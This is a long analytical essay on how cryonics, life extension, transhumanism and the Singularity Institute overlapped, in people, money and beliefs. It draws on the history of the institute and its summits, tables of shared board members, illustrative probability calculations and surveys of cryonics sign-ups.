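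De Grey did not expect the first treatments to repair all damage. In Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an extract from the 2007 book he wrote with Michael Rae, he imagines people who have their first treatment at 60 and are biologically 60 again at 80. They carry 20 years of easily repaired damage and 80 years of damage that is difficult to repair, so the treatment that first gave them 20 years might give them only ten more, but researchers will have had 20 years to improve it. With laboratory mice, researchers would have only about two years, which is why de Grey thinks that people could reach escape velocity and mice could not. He estimates that researchers would at first need to halve the damage they cannot repair about every 40 years, and could progress more slowly after that.

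The argument assumes that progress continues once the first treatments work. De Grey supports this with the history of aviation. Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years after the first powered flight, the first jet airliner followed 22 years later, and Concorde came about 20 years after that. But by the time the book came out, Concorde had stopped flying and no faster airliner had replaced it.

Ray Kurzweil describes four "bridges" to a much longer life, each of which has to keep a person alive only until the next is available. The first is making the best use of present medicine, diet and supplements, and the second is biotechnology. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, expects the third, medical nanorobots, in the 2030s and the fourth, a back-up copy of the mind, in the mid-2040s.

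A small calculation shows why he cares so much about timing. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) quotes his estimate of current progress: "you lose a year, you get back four months". At that rate, someone with ten years left would live for fifteen. If, for illustration, the annual gain instead grew by a tenth of a year every year, it would pass a full year in the eighth year. By then the person would have used up about 2.6 of the ten years, and the remaining 7.4 would start to increase. Someone who began with two years left would die during the fourth year, before the annual gain reached a full year.

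Kurzweil has reason to doubt his dates for life extension. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, recalls that in 2009 he thought technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which it could not. In 2024 he expected the most diligent people to reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030, and at 78, according to Ynetnews, he put it at around 2032. Cryonics has long been his backup plan, and The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil’s Plan* listed it as such in 2002. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he takes about 80 pills a day and calls freezing "the fallback".

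For Kurzweil, then, the causes form a single plan for his own survival, but they also compete. *Optimism versus cryonics*, a post from the rationalist community, calls cryonics the most pessimistic position an immortalist can take, because optimists expect someone to cure ageing or build a friendly AI before they die. The more firmly a healthy forty-year-old believes in Kurzweil's timetable, the less reason they have to pay for cryonics, even though the timetable and cryonics may depend on the same technology.

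### What has to survive

On the pattern view, cryonics and uploading preserve the same thing, the information in the brain, but differ in what carries it afterwards. Bostrom (2003), in the World Transhumanist Association's *The Transhumanist FAQ*, writes that uploading should work for cryonics patients whose brains are sufficiently intact. The version of the view he describes also requires that people's earlier states help to cause their later ones. Anyone who accepts this view should treat better preservation of brain structure as good news for both.

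Some surgery supports part of the idea, because it suggests that a mind can survive a pause in the brain's activity. In certain operations surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the patient later wakes up as the same person. A reader raised this in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, and another replied that a few minutes of cold are very different from a decade frozen. These operations give no evidence that a mind can survive the damage of freezing.

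Cryonics does not depend on the pattern view, however. Yudkowsky, who accepts that view, points out that a future doctor could read the information in a brain and then put the same atoms back in their old places to satisfy people who care about atoms, though he thinks the phrase "same atoms" has no meaning in physics. A cryonicist can therefore accept repair by Merkle's robots but refuse to be uploaded. Robert Ettinger doubted that every proposed form of revival would bring the patient back.

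Uploading also has a problem that repair in place avoids. Bostrom asks which of several identical uploads would be you. If two copies wake up and lead separate lives, they are two people, so they cannot both be the one person who was scanned. Kurzweil concedes that whether a restored back-up is really you is a question for philosophy, not science. No experiment on frozen tissue will answer it, so someone who becomes convinced that cryonics works still needs another argument before trusting an upload.

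### Death and nature

Most supporters of cryonics, life extension and transhumanism think that death is bad even in old age, and that nature is no guide to what is right. Drexler used evolution to defend the second claim in his 1985 talk. He argued that for most of history, people who tried to avoid dying were wasting their time, so evolution favoured minds and cultures that accepted death. But evolution is not necessarily good, and nobody has to like what it produces. Bostrom similarly complains of "deathist values", and Yudkowsky describes cryonicists as people who have decided that nobody's death is "part of the plan".

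Drexler's explanation of why people accept death is a weaker argument against accepting it than it seems. The wish to go on living also evolved, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the acceptance of death, it should also discredit the fear of it. The case against death therefore has to rest on what people lose by dying.

Even a sound case against death would not make any of the technology more likely to work. Someone who thinks dying at ninety is a tragedy has no more reason than anyone else to expect robots to repair frozen brains. That value does affect the decision to sign up for cryonics, since a further life is worth more to a person who would love to live for centuries. The same person also has more to gain from research on ageing and from uploading. A shared value is therefore a good reason to look into all of these projects, but a very weak reason to believe that any of them will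 work. Yudkowsky suggests that people who do not sign up have lost hope in the future or stopped valuing their own lives, but they may love life and simply think that freezing destroys the brain.

### An invented example

A calculation can show how much believing in one cause should raise belief in another that depends on the same technology. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let F be the claim that molecular repair becomes feasible, with a probability of 0.3.

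| | If F holds | If F fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics works | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.067 |
| Ageing is controlled | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.215 |

The overall probability for cryonics is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067, and the same method gives the figure for ageing. The two are also assumed to be independent given F, so anyone who already knew whether molecular repair was feasible would learn nothing about cryonics from news about ageing.

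If someone learns that ageing will be controlled, the probability of F rises from 0.3 to 0.18/0.215, or about 0.84, because 0.18 of the 0.215 came from the case in which F holds. The probability that cryonics works then becomes 0.84 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.01, or about 0.17.

Learning that ageing will be controlled would make cryonics two and a half times as likely to work, but the odds would still be about five to one against it. Nobody has learned this, and a person who only became more confident that ageing will be controlled, moving from 0.215 to 0.5, should raise their probability that cryonics will work to only about 0.10. At the starting figure of 0.215, the probability that both succeed is under 0.04, which is lower than the probability of either alone. Anyone who finds the whole set convincing because the causes seem to fit together is counting the same uncertain premise several times.

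Signing up for cryonics can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work. If the probability of success is 0.067, a further life has to be worth about fifteen times the cost of signing up, and at 0.17 about six times. Some people would value a further life so highly that almost any probability would justify the cost. Robert Munafo, a contributor to the extropian FAQ that Hibbert and colleagues wrote, compared Merkle's table of outcomes in a 2010 note with Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should live as though God exists because they have everything to gain and nothing to lose. This reasoning shows that a person might sensibly pay for cryonics, but it doesn't make cryonics more likely to work.

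Merkle's own estimate is much higher, at 85 per cent or more, but it assumes reasonably good preservation, the arrival of molecular nanotechnology roughly as expected, and no dystopian future. It is therefore comparable to the 0.2 in the table, not the 0.067. If 0.85 replaces the 0.2 and F stays at 0.3, cryonics still has only about a 26 per cent chance. Merkle would object to the 0.3, since he considers the technology inevitable, so most of the disagreement is about F.

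He also warns that sceptics may wrongly multiply the chances that civilisation survives, that the cryonics organisation survives and that someone has the resources to revive its patients, as if they were independent. If each chance is one half, this gives one in eight. But an organisation cannot outlast civilisation, and if it survives it probably has resources, so the right answer may be nearer to one half.

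### Where the links fail

The example assumes that ageing is hard to control without molecular repair. De Grey denies this. He proposes seven kinds of therapy, each for a different type of damage, and argues that they need no further conceptual breakthroughs, let alone a superintelligence. If he is right and ageing has a 0.5 chance of coming under control even when F fails, learning that it will be controlled raises the probability that cryonics works from 0.067 to only about 0.075. Ordinary biology could therefore bring ageing under control while giving people almost no additional reason to expect cryonics to work.

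The argument from superintelligence to the other causes assumes that a superintelligence would help people. I. J. Good noted this condition, and Bostrom calls whether superintelligence will benefit or harm people the paramount question. An AI that killed everyone would also destroy cryonics patients, if only because nobody would be left to replenish the liquid nitrogen. If molecular repair comes only from a superintelligence, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, the 0.2 in the table falls to 0.1 and the overall chance for cryonics falls to 0.037. Merkle's 85 per cent excludes such futures. For anyone who takes the danger seriously, a stronger belief in an intelligence explosion may make cryonics look less promising.

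The danger also gives supporters different interests. Someone with ten years to live may lose their chance of survival if nanorobots arrive in fifteen, while a patient in liquid nitrogen can wait a century for safer AI. This difference matters in the current dispute over delaying AI.

People can believe a forecast without wanting it to come true. Someone can accept Good's reasoning, expect machines to overtake people, and hope that governments prevent it. That person might also regard death as natural and not want to be frozen or enhanced. A transhumanist can campaign for safer enhancement drugs while thinking an intelligence explosion is a fantasy. Someone who believes that cryonics patients will be revived does have good reason to expect that medicine will also control ageing. But someone who expects a Singularity has little reason to sign up with Alcor until they have decided whether the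 machines would be safe.

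## Was the Singularity Institute at the centre of the network?

From about 2006 to 2012, the Singularity Institute seems to have shared more people with the main cryonics, life-extension, nanotechnology and transhumanist organisations than any of those organisations shared with the others. It also ran the conference where their leaders were most likely to meet. But the network was older than the institute, and the cryonicists in particular hardly depended on the institute.

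### An offshoot of the Extropians

Eliezer Yudkowsky was recruiting Singularitarians more than a year before he had an institute for them to support. In April 1999 he announced his Singularitarian mailing list on the Extropians' mailing list. The new list's charter, in Yudkowsky's *LIST* (1999), proposed to pool its members' "time, brains, influence, and money". On New Year's Day 2000 he sent a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), to both lists and to another for transhumanists. He wrote that it was not speculation and added, "I intend to spend my life making it real."

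That July Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who became Sabine Atkins. The couple provided the money. *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopaedia entry, reports that the two men met on the Extropians' list, where both had been regulars for several years.

The institute then looked for support among the same people. In April 2001, when it could take tax-deductible donations, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He also ran a discussion list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", for people who were no longer shocked by the strangest ideas about the future. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the list's first live chat, which was held in February 2002 on a server lent by the Extropy Institute.

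Eric Drexler's Foresight Institute provided another audience. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky "rushed out" a new version of his AI design in May 2000 in time for a Foresight gathering. Foresight's supporters held a special session on the Singularity the following spring, and Yudkowsky spoke to them in 2003. In these years the institute was a small branch of the network and depended on the older organisations for its audiences.

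### From building AI to making it safe

The institute stated on its first tax returns that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent towards people. It planned to write a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own design, and let it set off an intelligence explosion. The institute began developing its own programming language for this, which Yudkowsky (2001) introduced to supporters in *flare announcement*. Within a year the staff had decided that inventing a language only showed how little they understood the theory, and they officially cancelled the language in 2003.

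Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky changed his mind about the danger, realising that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length paper of June 2001, he argued that a machine would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers painstakingly gave it. It would therefore lack arrogance and competitiveness, but also empathy. If a machine without empathy is weak, people can switch it off and try again. If it can redesign itself until it is far more capable than its makers, they may get only one attempt.

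By 2004 this had become official policy. Tyler Emerson, the institute's new executive director, promised in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, that it would not start a project that could threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the result would be good for everyone (Emerson, 2004). Yet the institute still meant to build the world's first general AI itself. Emerson reported that the design framework was "close to completion" and advertised for programmers to join a team of two, one of whom was Yudkowsky. Almost seven years later the staff were still trying to lay what they called "the basic groundwork".

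The institute's aim, as stated in its tax returns, changed more slowly than Yudkowsky's opinions. From 2007 the aim was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and to encourage other researchers. In 2010 it changed to developing the theory of such a machine and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. In 2013 it was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the institute would build such an intelligence only "as necessary". The institute therefore had less and less in common with people who simply wanted the Singularity to come soon, but it kept appearing at the same events.

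### Conferences and advisers

Michael Anissimov, then an institute volunteer, spoke at the World Transhumanist Association's TransVision conference at Yale in 2003. The institute sponsored the next two conferences, in Toronto in 2004 and Caracas in 2005, but it cannot have given much money. Emerson's bulletin lists donations of about $9,000 for March and April 2004, of which $7,000 came from Edwin Evans. The institute was also looking for someone to match $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

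Sponsorship did bring its staff together with the leaders of other groups. The Toronto speakers included Nick Bostrom, who chaired the association, Natasha Vita-More, then president of the Extropy Institute, and Aubrey de Grey, who co-founded a prize for researchers who keep mice alive longer. By the end of the year, Bostrom, de Grey, Ray Kurzweil and Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson had joined the institute's new advisory board. In 2005 the institute gave talks to the Immortality Institute, a life-extension group, and to the Terasem Foundation, which promotes preserving people's minds as digital records. It moved to Silicon Valley that February because dozens of its donors and supporters already lived there.

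Kurzweil became a director in 2007. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel became director of research, and the institute helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build general AI. The appointment was odd because Goertzel disagreed with the institute's argument that Friendly AI was necessary. In 2009 he also joined the board of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association (Mormon Transhumanist Association, *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board*, 2009). IEET (2010), the website of a transhumanist think tank, announced that he would chair Humanity+ in 2010.

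Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009, stood for the same board in January 2010. His statement is in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010). He described his work for the institute as "professionally active in the H+ world", so he, at least, saw it as a transhumanist organisation. He also mentioned a paper he had co-written on defences against dangerous nanotechnology.

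A place on an advisory board is weaker evidence, because it may require little more than lending one's name. According to Edge's *Aubrey de Grey*, de Grey sat on the scientific advisory boards of "numerous" organisations. In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell told institute staff that many impressive people had a loose connection with the institute, for instance by speaking at its conference, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

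### Who paid for it

The PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel began to fund the institute in the winter of 2005–06, when he offered to match donations up to $100,000. Donors gave the full amount, and he joined the advisory board in February 2006. In 2007 he backed a $400,000 challenge, as Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported. The institute promoted the challenge with a video that included interviews with de Grey and Peterson.

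*SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong contributor's examination of the institute's tax filings, lists three large gifts for 2007, totalling $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that Thiel had put up half of the $400,000 matching fund, or $200,000. Some of his money may have arrived in another year, or the other donors may not have given enough to trigger the full match.

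The contributor had expected a broad base of small donors but found that the institute relied heavily on a few rich ones. Staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Thiel therefore gave between 36 and 50 per cent of the total. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, a 2011 fundraising appeal by the institute, included finding a wider range of funders among its plans. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had by then become a major supporter, and he and Edwin Evans had offered to match up to $125,000 in donations the previous winter.

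The institute was tiny for an organisation with such prominent advisers. It had four full-time employees in early 2011: Yudkowsky on about $80,000 a year, Vassar on $60,000, a chief operating officer on $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon on $36,000. Visiting fellows got a room and meals, and some also received $1,500 a month. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts of $631,794. Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who later became the chief operating officer, uncovered the theft.

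The Singularity Institute competed for the same money as de Grey's Methuselah Foundation, which supported research on ageing. In Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), a supporter of the foundation wrote that the two shared major donors, volunteers and supporters, and raised much of their money in the same places. The writer, who knew both groups, joked that anyone who wandered into a strategy meeting might need "a few moments of counting heads" to work out whose it was. This suggests that lists of directors miss much of the overlap.

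### The Singularity Summits

The institute became widely visible through the Singularity Summit, which it started in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel. The first summit was held at Stanford and was free and open to the public. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, the announcement, lists speakers including Max More of the Extropians, Drexler and Peterson from nanotechnology, Bostrom from the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky and Thiel. Almost every part of the network was represented, along with outsiders such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who opposes human enhancement.

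The Summit then took place every year until 2012, moving between San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The institute began charging for tickets in 2008. That year's partners included Foresight, Thiel's investment firm, Cartmell's company and Martine Rothblatt's biotechnology company, United Therapeutics, according to the press release that Fox (2008) forwarded to the SL4 list in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*. Alcor's *Cryonics Magazine* (2008) reports that Rothblatt had joined Alcor's scientific advisory board in May 2008.

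More than 800 people attended the conference in New York in 2009, when a weekend ticket cost $498. The Singularity Institute counted over 600 people and 22 speakers in San Francisco the next year. By then the conference was making a small profit.

As the Summit grew, fewer of the network's older leaders spoke at it. According to the speaker lists, Drexler, More and Bostrom spoke only in 2006, Peterson spoke for the last time in 2007, and de Grey spoke only in 2009. The speakers in 2010 included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the professional sceptic James Randi. The twenty speakers in 2012 included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker. Kurzweil was the only person who spoke at all seven Summits.

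Journalists tended to present the Summit as a gathering of one movement. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first Summit a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) applied that label to the whole New York audience, and described the Singularity as the point at which machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" human intelligence. This is close to Kurzweil's version and leaves out Yudkowsky's main worry, that the machine might not care about people.

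Vassar, who organised the 2009 Summit, himself called it "the largest H+ conference to date" in the statement that the Mormon Transhumanist Association published, so journalists who described it as a transhumanist event did not invent the label.

### Recruiting through LessWrong

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. He eventually wrote it as a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used those posts to launch LessWrong, a community site for discussing how to think more clearly.

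In its review of 2009, the Singularity Institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) wrote that 15 LessWrong users had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce the risk of human extinction. Several of the institute's larger donors first came into contact with it through a Harry Potter story about rationality that Yudkowsky began in 2010.

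A newcomer could now find the institute through essays on probability and bias without having heard of the Extropians. Vassar still told Humanity+ voters that the fellows programme was bringing graduate students "into the H+ community". He was asking for their votes, so he had a reason to describe the students as transhumanists whether or not they saw themselves that way. The contributor who examined the tax filings did have ties to cryonics. This person found the institute's programmes through LessWrong and decided to donate, and mentioned already being a member of Alcor and giving money to it.

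### Counting shared people

An organisation can be at the centre of a network because it shares people with many others, or because the others would be disconnected without it. The table below allows a rough check of both for about 2006 to 2011. It lists people who held positions in, or gave large sums to, at least two of five organisations. An asterisk marks an ordinary membership or a position with no date.

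| Person | Singularity Institute | Alcor | Foresight | Humanity+ | Methuselah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | director | member* | adviser* | | |
| Christine Peterson | adviser | member* | co-founder | | |
| Aubrey de Grey | adviser | board* | | | chairman |
| Nick Bostrom | adviser | | | director | |
| Ben Goertzel | research director | | | director | |
| Peter Thiel | adviser, donor | | | | donor |
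| Marvin Minsky | | board* | board* | | |
| James Clement | | director | | executive director | |

The memberships and the Alcor board places marked with asterisks come from LittleSis, an online database of connections between influential people. Its page *Christine Peterson*, for example, lists Peterson as an Alcor member. LittleSis also lists de Grey and Minsky under "Board Members" at Alcor, without specifying which board. Kurzweil's place at Foresight comes from an undated Foresight Institute notice, *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*.

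The next table counts the people that each pair of organisations shared. The figures in brackets leave out everything with an asterisk.

| | Alcor | Foresight | Humanity+ | Methuselah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | 3 (0) | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Alcor | | 3 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (0) |
| Foresight | | | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Humanity+ | | | | 0 (0) |

The Singularity Institute has the most links with nine, just ahead of Alcor with eight. Foresight has five, and Humanity+ and Methuselah have three each. Without the entries marked by asterisks, the institute has five links, Humanity+ three, Methuselah two, and Alcor and Foresight one each. Excluding those entries widens the institute's lead from one link to two, but removes its connection with Alcor.

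On the fuller count, the institute and Alcor each shared at least one person with Foresight, Humanity+ and Methuselah, so removing either one would leave those three connected through the other. If both were removed, the three would have nobody in common. On the stricter count, removing the institute would leave only one link, James Clement, who connected Alcor and Humanity+.

Clement's career shows how someone could move through the network without the institute's help. Alcor's *Cryonics Magazine* (2009) reports that he was a law student when he saw Pearson and Shaw's *Life Extension* in a shop window, bought it and read all 950 pages. He later read *Engines of Creation*, and he signed up with Alcor in 2001 after finding its website through Kurzweil's newsletter. He worked for a life-extension foundation, ran the World Transhumanist Association for 18 months and joined Alcor's board in December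 2008. The magazine also pictures him at that year's Singularity Summit, so he did meet people there, but by then he had been a cryonicist for seven years.

The table probably favours the institute, because much of the evidence comes from accounts of the institute and its advisers. Humanity+'s records are a fairer check. The Mormon Transhumanist Association named eight people as Humanity+ directors for 2009. Only Goertzel held a position at the institute, although another, Jonas Lamis, had helped to run the 2008 Summit. Ten people stood for the Humanity+ board in January 2010. They included Vassar, who was the institute's president, Joel Pitt, who had received institute money to work on OpenCog, and Vita-More, who advised Alcor. Three candidates sat on boards of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, so the foundation had more links to the candidates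 than the institute did.

Candidates mention whatever they think will win votes, so these counts are minimums. They still suggest that active transhumanists in 2010 saw the institute as one of several familiar organisations.

### Thiel and Kurzweil

Thiel supported more of the network than the institute could. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported. Live Forever Club puts his foundation's total gifts to the institute, including those made after the institute changed its name, at just over $1.6 million, less than half the size of that pledge.

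In December 2010 Thiel invited a couple of hundred wealthy people to an evening in San Francisco, where eight of his favourite organisations each had about five minutes to present their goals. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* lists them as Foresight, Humanity+, the Singularity Institute, Singularity University, the X Prize Foundation, the Santa Fe Institute, the Seasteading Institute and the SENS Foundation. The Seasteading Institute wanted to build independent cities at sea, and the SENS Foundation had taken over de Grey's research from Methuselah. Thiel offered to match gifts of up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation, which Xconomy estimated could cost him $1.6 million.

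If matching offers counted as gifts in the table, Thiel would connect every part of the network except cryonics, since Alcor was not among the eight. But he didn't bring these people together. Bostrom, Peterson, Kurzweil and de Grey were all advising the institute by the end of 2004, a year before his first matching challenge, and the links between Alcor and Foresight dated from the 1980s. His money allowed organisations that were already connected to hire staff and hold larger events. An evening for donors also gave outsiders a reason to see them as a group, and Xconomy described transhumanism, reversing ageing and ocean cities together as "barely conceivable and arguably loony".

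Kurzweil has a better claim to have held the network together. He had links with the institute, Alcor and Foresight, and LittleSis also lists him as a member of the Extropy Institute. He sits on the board of Rothblatt's company (United Therapeutics, *Ray Kurzweil*). He helped to start the Summit and spoke at every one, and his newsletter led Clement to Alcor. In 2009 he became head of Singularity University, a new school for futurists backed by Google and NASA (Riikonen 2009, *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, posted to the SL4 list). But the Extropians and the early cryonicists had found one another without him.

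Much of the institute's prominence came from the Summit. Four employees and some visiting fellows could not have attracted much attention with papers on decision theory, but they could hire a hall and invite famous people. For a weekend each year, the institute was where the network met. For the rest of the year, Alcor looked after its patients and de Grey's foundation funded biology without needing anything from the institute.

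### The sale of the Summit

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, wanted the institute to concentrate on research. In December 2012 it sold the Summit, its name and its web address to Singularity University. Joshua Fox, who had circulated the press release for the 2008 Summit, welcomed the sale because he thought the event had always been "off-topic" for the institute. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) asked donors to support its "transition from a movement-building phase into a research phase" and reported on a week of work on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

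On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Anissimov, who had represented it at transhumanist events since 2003, left the same month. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form. EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement, took on some of the Summit's character, and Willey Labenz organised it in some years after leaving the institute.

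## How many people really held several of these beliefs at once?

A few dozen active people could have produced most of the links between boards and conferences, so those links are poor evidence about ordinary members. About a dozen surveys of members, readers and curious outsiders between 1998 and 2023 found real overlap in their beliefs, but much less for cryonics than for the other causes.

Most of these surveys report how many people held each belief, but not how many held two together. However, if *a* per cent of a group hold one belief and *b* per cent hold another, the share holding both must be between *a* + *b* − 100 per cent and the smaller of the two figures.

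### Transhumanists

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005, and more than 1,100 replied, 45 per cent of them from the United States. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) lists the ten statements with the most agreement. Eighty per cent of respondents thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer, and 78 per cent would consider having their minds uploaded if that was the only way to continue as a conscious person. At least 58 per cent must therefore have agreed with both.

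Neither cryonics nor the Singularity is on the list. The tenth statement, on cloning, had 76 per cent support, so if the association asked members about either, support was lower.

The association wanted ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists, and 96 per cent of the respondents agreed with at least half. But the test is too easy, because a secular liberal could agree with five of the statements without wanting to live longer than usual. Those five concern openness to new technology, progress through human effort instead of divine help, a meaning of life that does not come from revelation, abortion rights, and the welfare of all sentient beings.

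The association released another survey in January 2008. Reynolds (2008), a critic, reports in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that 90 per cent of respondents were men. Almost a third of respondents expected technology to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds was surprised that so many people would promote technologies they expected to end so badly. A later poll suggests that this question measures something other than belief in a Singularity.

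Hughes's think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, polled its readers in 2013 on nearly the same statement, with the date moved to 2050. Only 52 per cent of those who supported singularitarianism agreed with the statement, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not support it. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) admits that it was unclear what the supporters meant by the Singularity. Few of them can have been Singularitarians in the strict sense of working to bring about a Singularity.

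In this poll, almost half of the respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. About two-thirds of the transhumanists were therefore also singularitarians. The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%, so nearly all the singularitarians must also have been transhumanists. The poll probably exaggerates this last overlap, because its respondents came from a transhumanist website, which people who expected a Singularity but disliked transhumanism had little reason to read.

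A poll from July 2012 found similar support for the Singularity. Terasem, the mind-preservation group, paid for 49 questions, and 818 people answered within nine days. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 80.4 per cent named radical life extension among their top ambitions. He also reports that 56.5 per cent predicted accelerating progress followed by a Singularity, while another quarter expected humanity to progress slowly. Between 37 and 56.5 per cent must therefore have both wanted radical life extension and expected a Singularity. Only 34.8 per cent cared much about colonising the moon, so Timothy Leary's "space migration" had lost most of its appeal to people who still wanted his other two aims, higher intelligence and longer life.

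### Who had signed up for cryonics

Signing up for cryonics takes money and paperwork, so having a contract is a stricter measure of commitment than saying in a survey that you want a very long life. In every survey that included a question about contracts, only a small share of respondents had one.

The rationalist site LessWrong has surveyed its readers in most years since 2009. In 2016, 47 of 2,565 respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. The foundation notes that two of the community's founders, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, publicly advocate cryonics. Of the 1,766 people who answered another question in the same survey, 252 named this advocacy as one of their main frustrations with the site.

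The next surveys had fewer respondents. *2022 Survey Results* reports that five of the 172 LessWrong readers who answered the cryonics question had signed up. A quarter said they would like to but had not got around to it, and 29 per cent did not want to. In 2023, 24 of 526 had signed up. The share who had signed up had more than doubled since 2016, but their number had halved. The simplest explanation is that casual readers stopped filling in the survey and the most committed carried on.

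Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog with close ties to LessWrong, answered a separate survey about cryonics in 2021. Of 2,551 people, 45 had signed up, nine were in the process of signing up and 1,140 did not intend to.

Ben Best of the Cryonics Institute surveyed a more mixed group through his own website. His *Life Extension Values Clarification Survey Results at 30-April-2008* (2008) shows that 853 of 2,612 respondents definitely believed in God and 830 did not believe at all. More than half, 1,362, had no desire for cryonics, and 52 had a contract with a provider.

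| Survey | People | Signed up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best's website, 2008 | 2,612 | 52 | 2.0% |
| LessWrong, 2016 | 2,565 | 47 | 1.8% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2021 | 2,551 | 45 | 1.8% |
| LessWrong, 2022 | 172 | 5 | 2.9% |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 526 | 24 | 4.6% |

The first three rates are almost the same, although the first group was far more religious than the other two. Best helped to run a cryonics organisation, so cryonicists had their own reasons to visit his site. A rate of about 2 per cent can therefore occur wherever cryonicists tend to gather, even without a community of rationalists.

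All these rates are far higher than the general population's. The Brain Preservation Foundation counted about 2,500 people signed up for cryonics worldwide in 2016, or roughly one in three million, and estimated that LessWrong's rate was 50,000 times higher. That comparison includes billions of people who could not have bought cryonics. But even if all 2,500 had lived in the United States, among about 320 million people, LessWrong's rate would still have been more than 2,000 times higher than the country's.

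The survey may have been answered only by unusually committed readers, but this cannot explain the whole difference. Even if LessWrong had 100,000 regular readers in 2016 and every cryonicist among them answered, the true rate would have been 0.047 per cent, still over a thousand times the world rate.

Far more people approve of cryonics than buy it. Hanson (2024), in *Cryonics Chances*, estimates that about 4,000 people worldwide have signed up, but reports that about 30 per cent of his followers and 10 per cent of his undergraduates say it makes sense for them. Counting everyone who approves of cryonics would therefore make the movement look much larger than counting contracts would.

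### Newcomers and veterans

In the 2013 LessWrong survey, 13 per cent of experienced members had signed up for cryonics and none of the newcomers had, according to *LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis of the surveys from 2009 to 2014. Among newcomers, 48 per cent rejected the idea entirely, compared with 25 per cent of experienced members. If LessWrong drew in people who already liked cryonics, newcomers should have signed up about as often as experienced members.

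Spending longer in the community may have changed people's minds, or simply given them time to complete the forms. The early members may also have differed from the start. The analysis suggests that more of them may have been committed transhumanists, while Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story later brought in people with more ordinary interests. The surveys cannot separate these explanations because they did not follow the same people from year to year.

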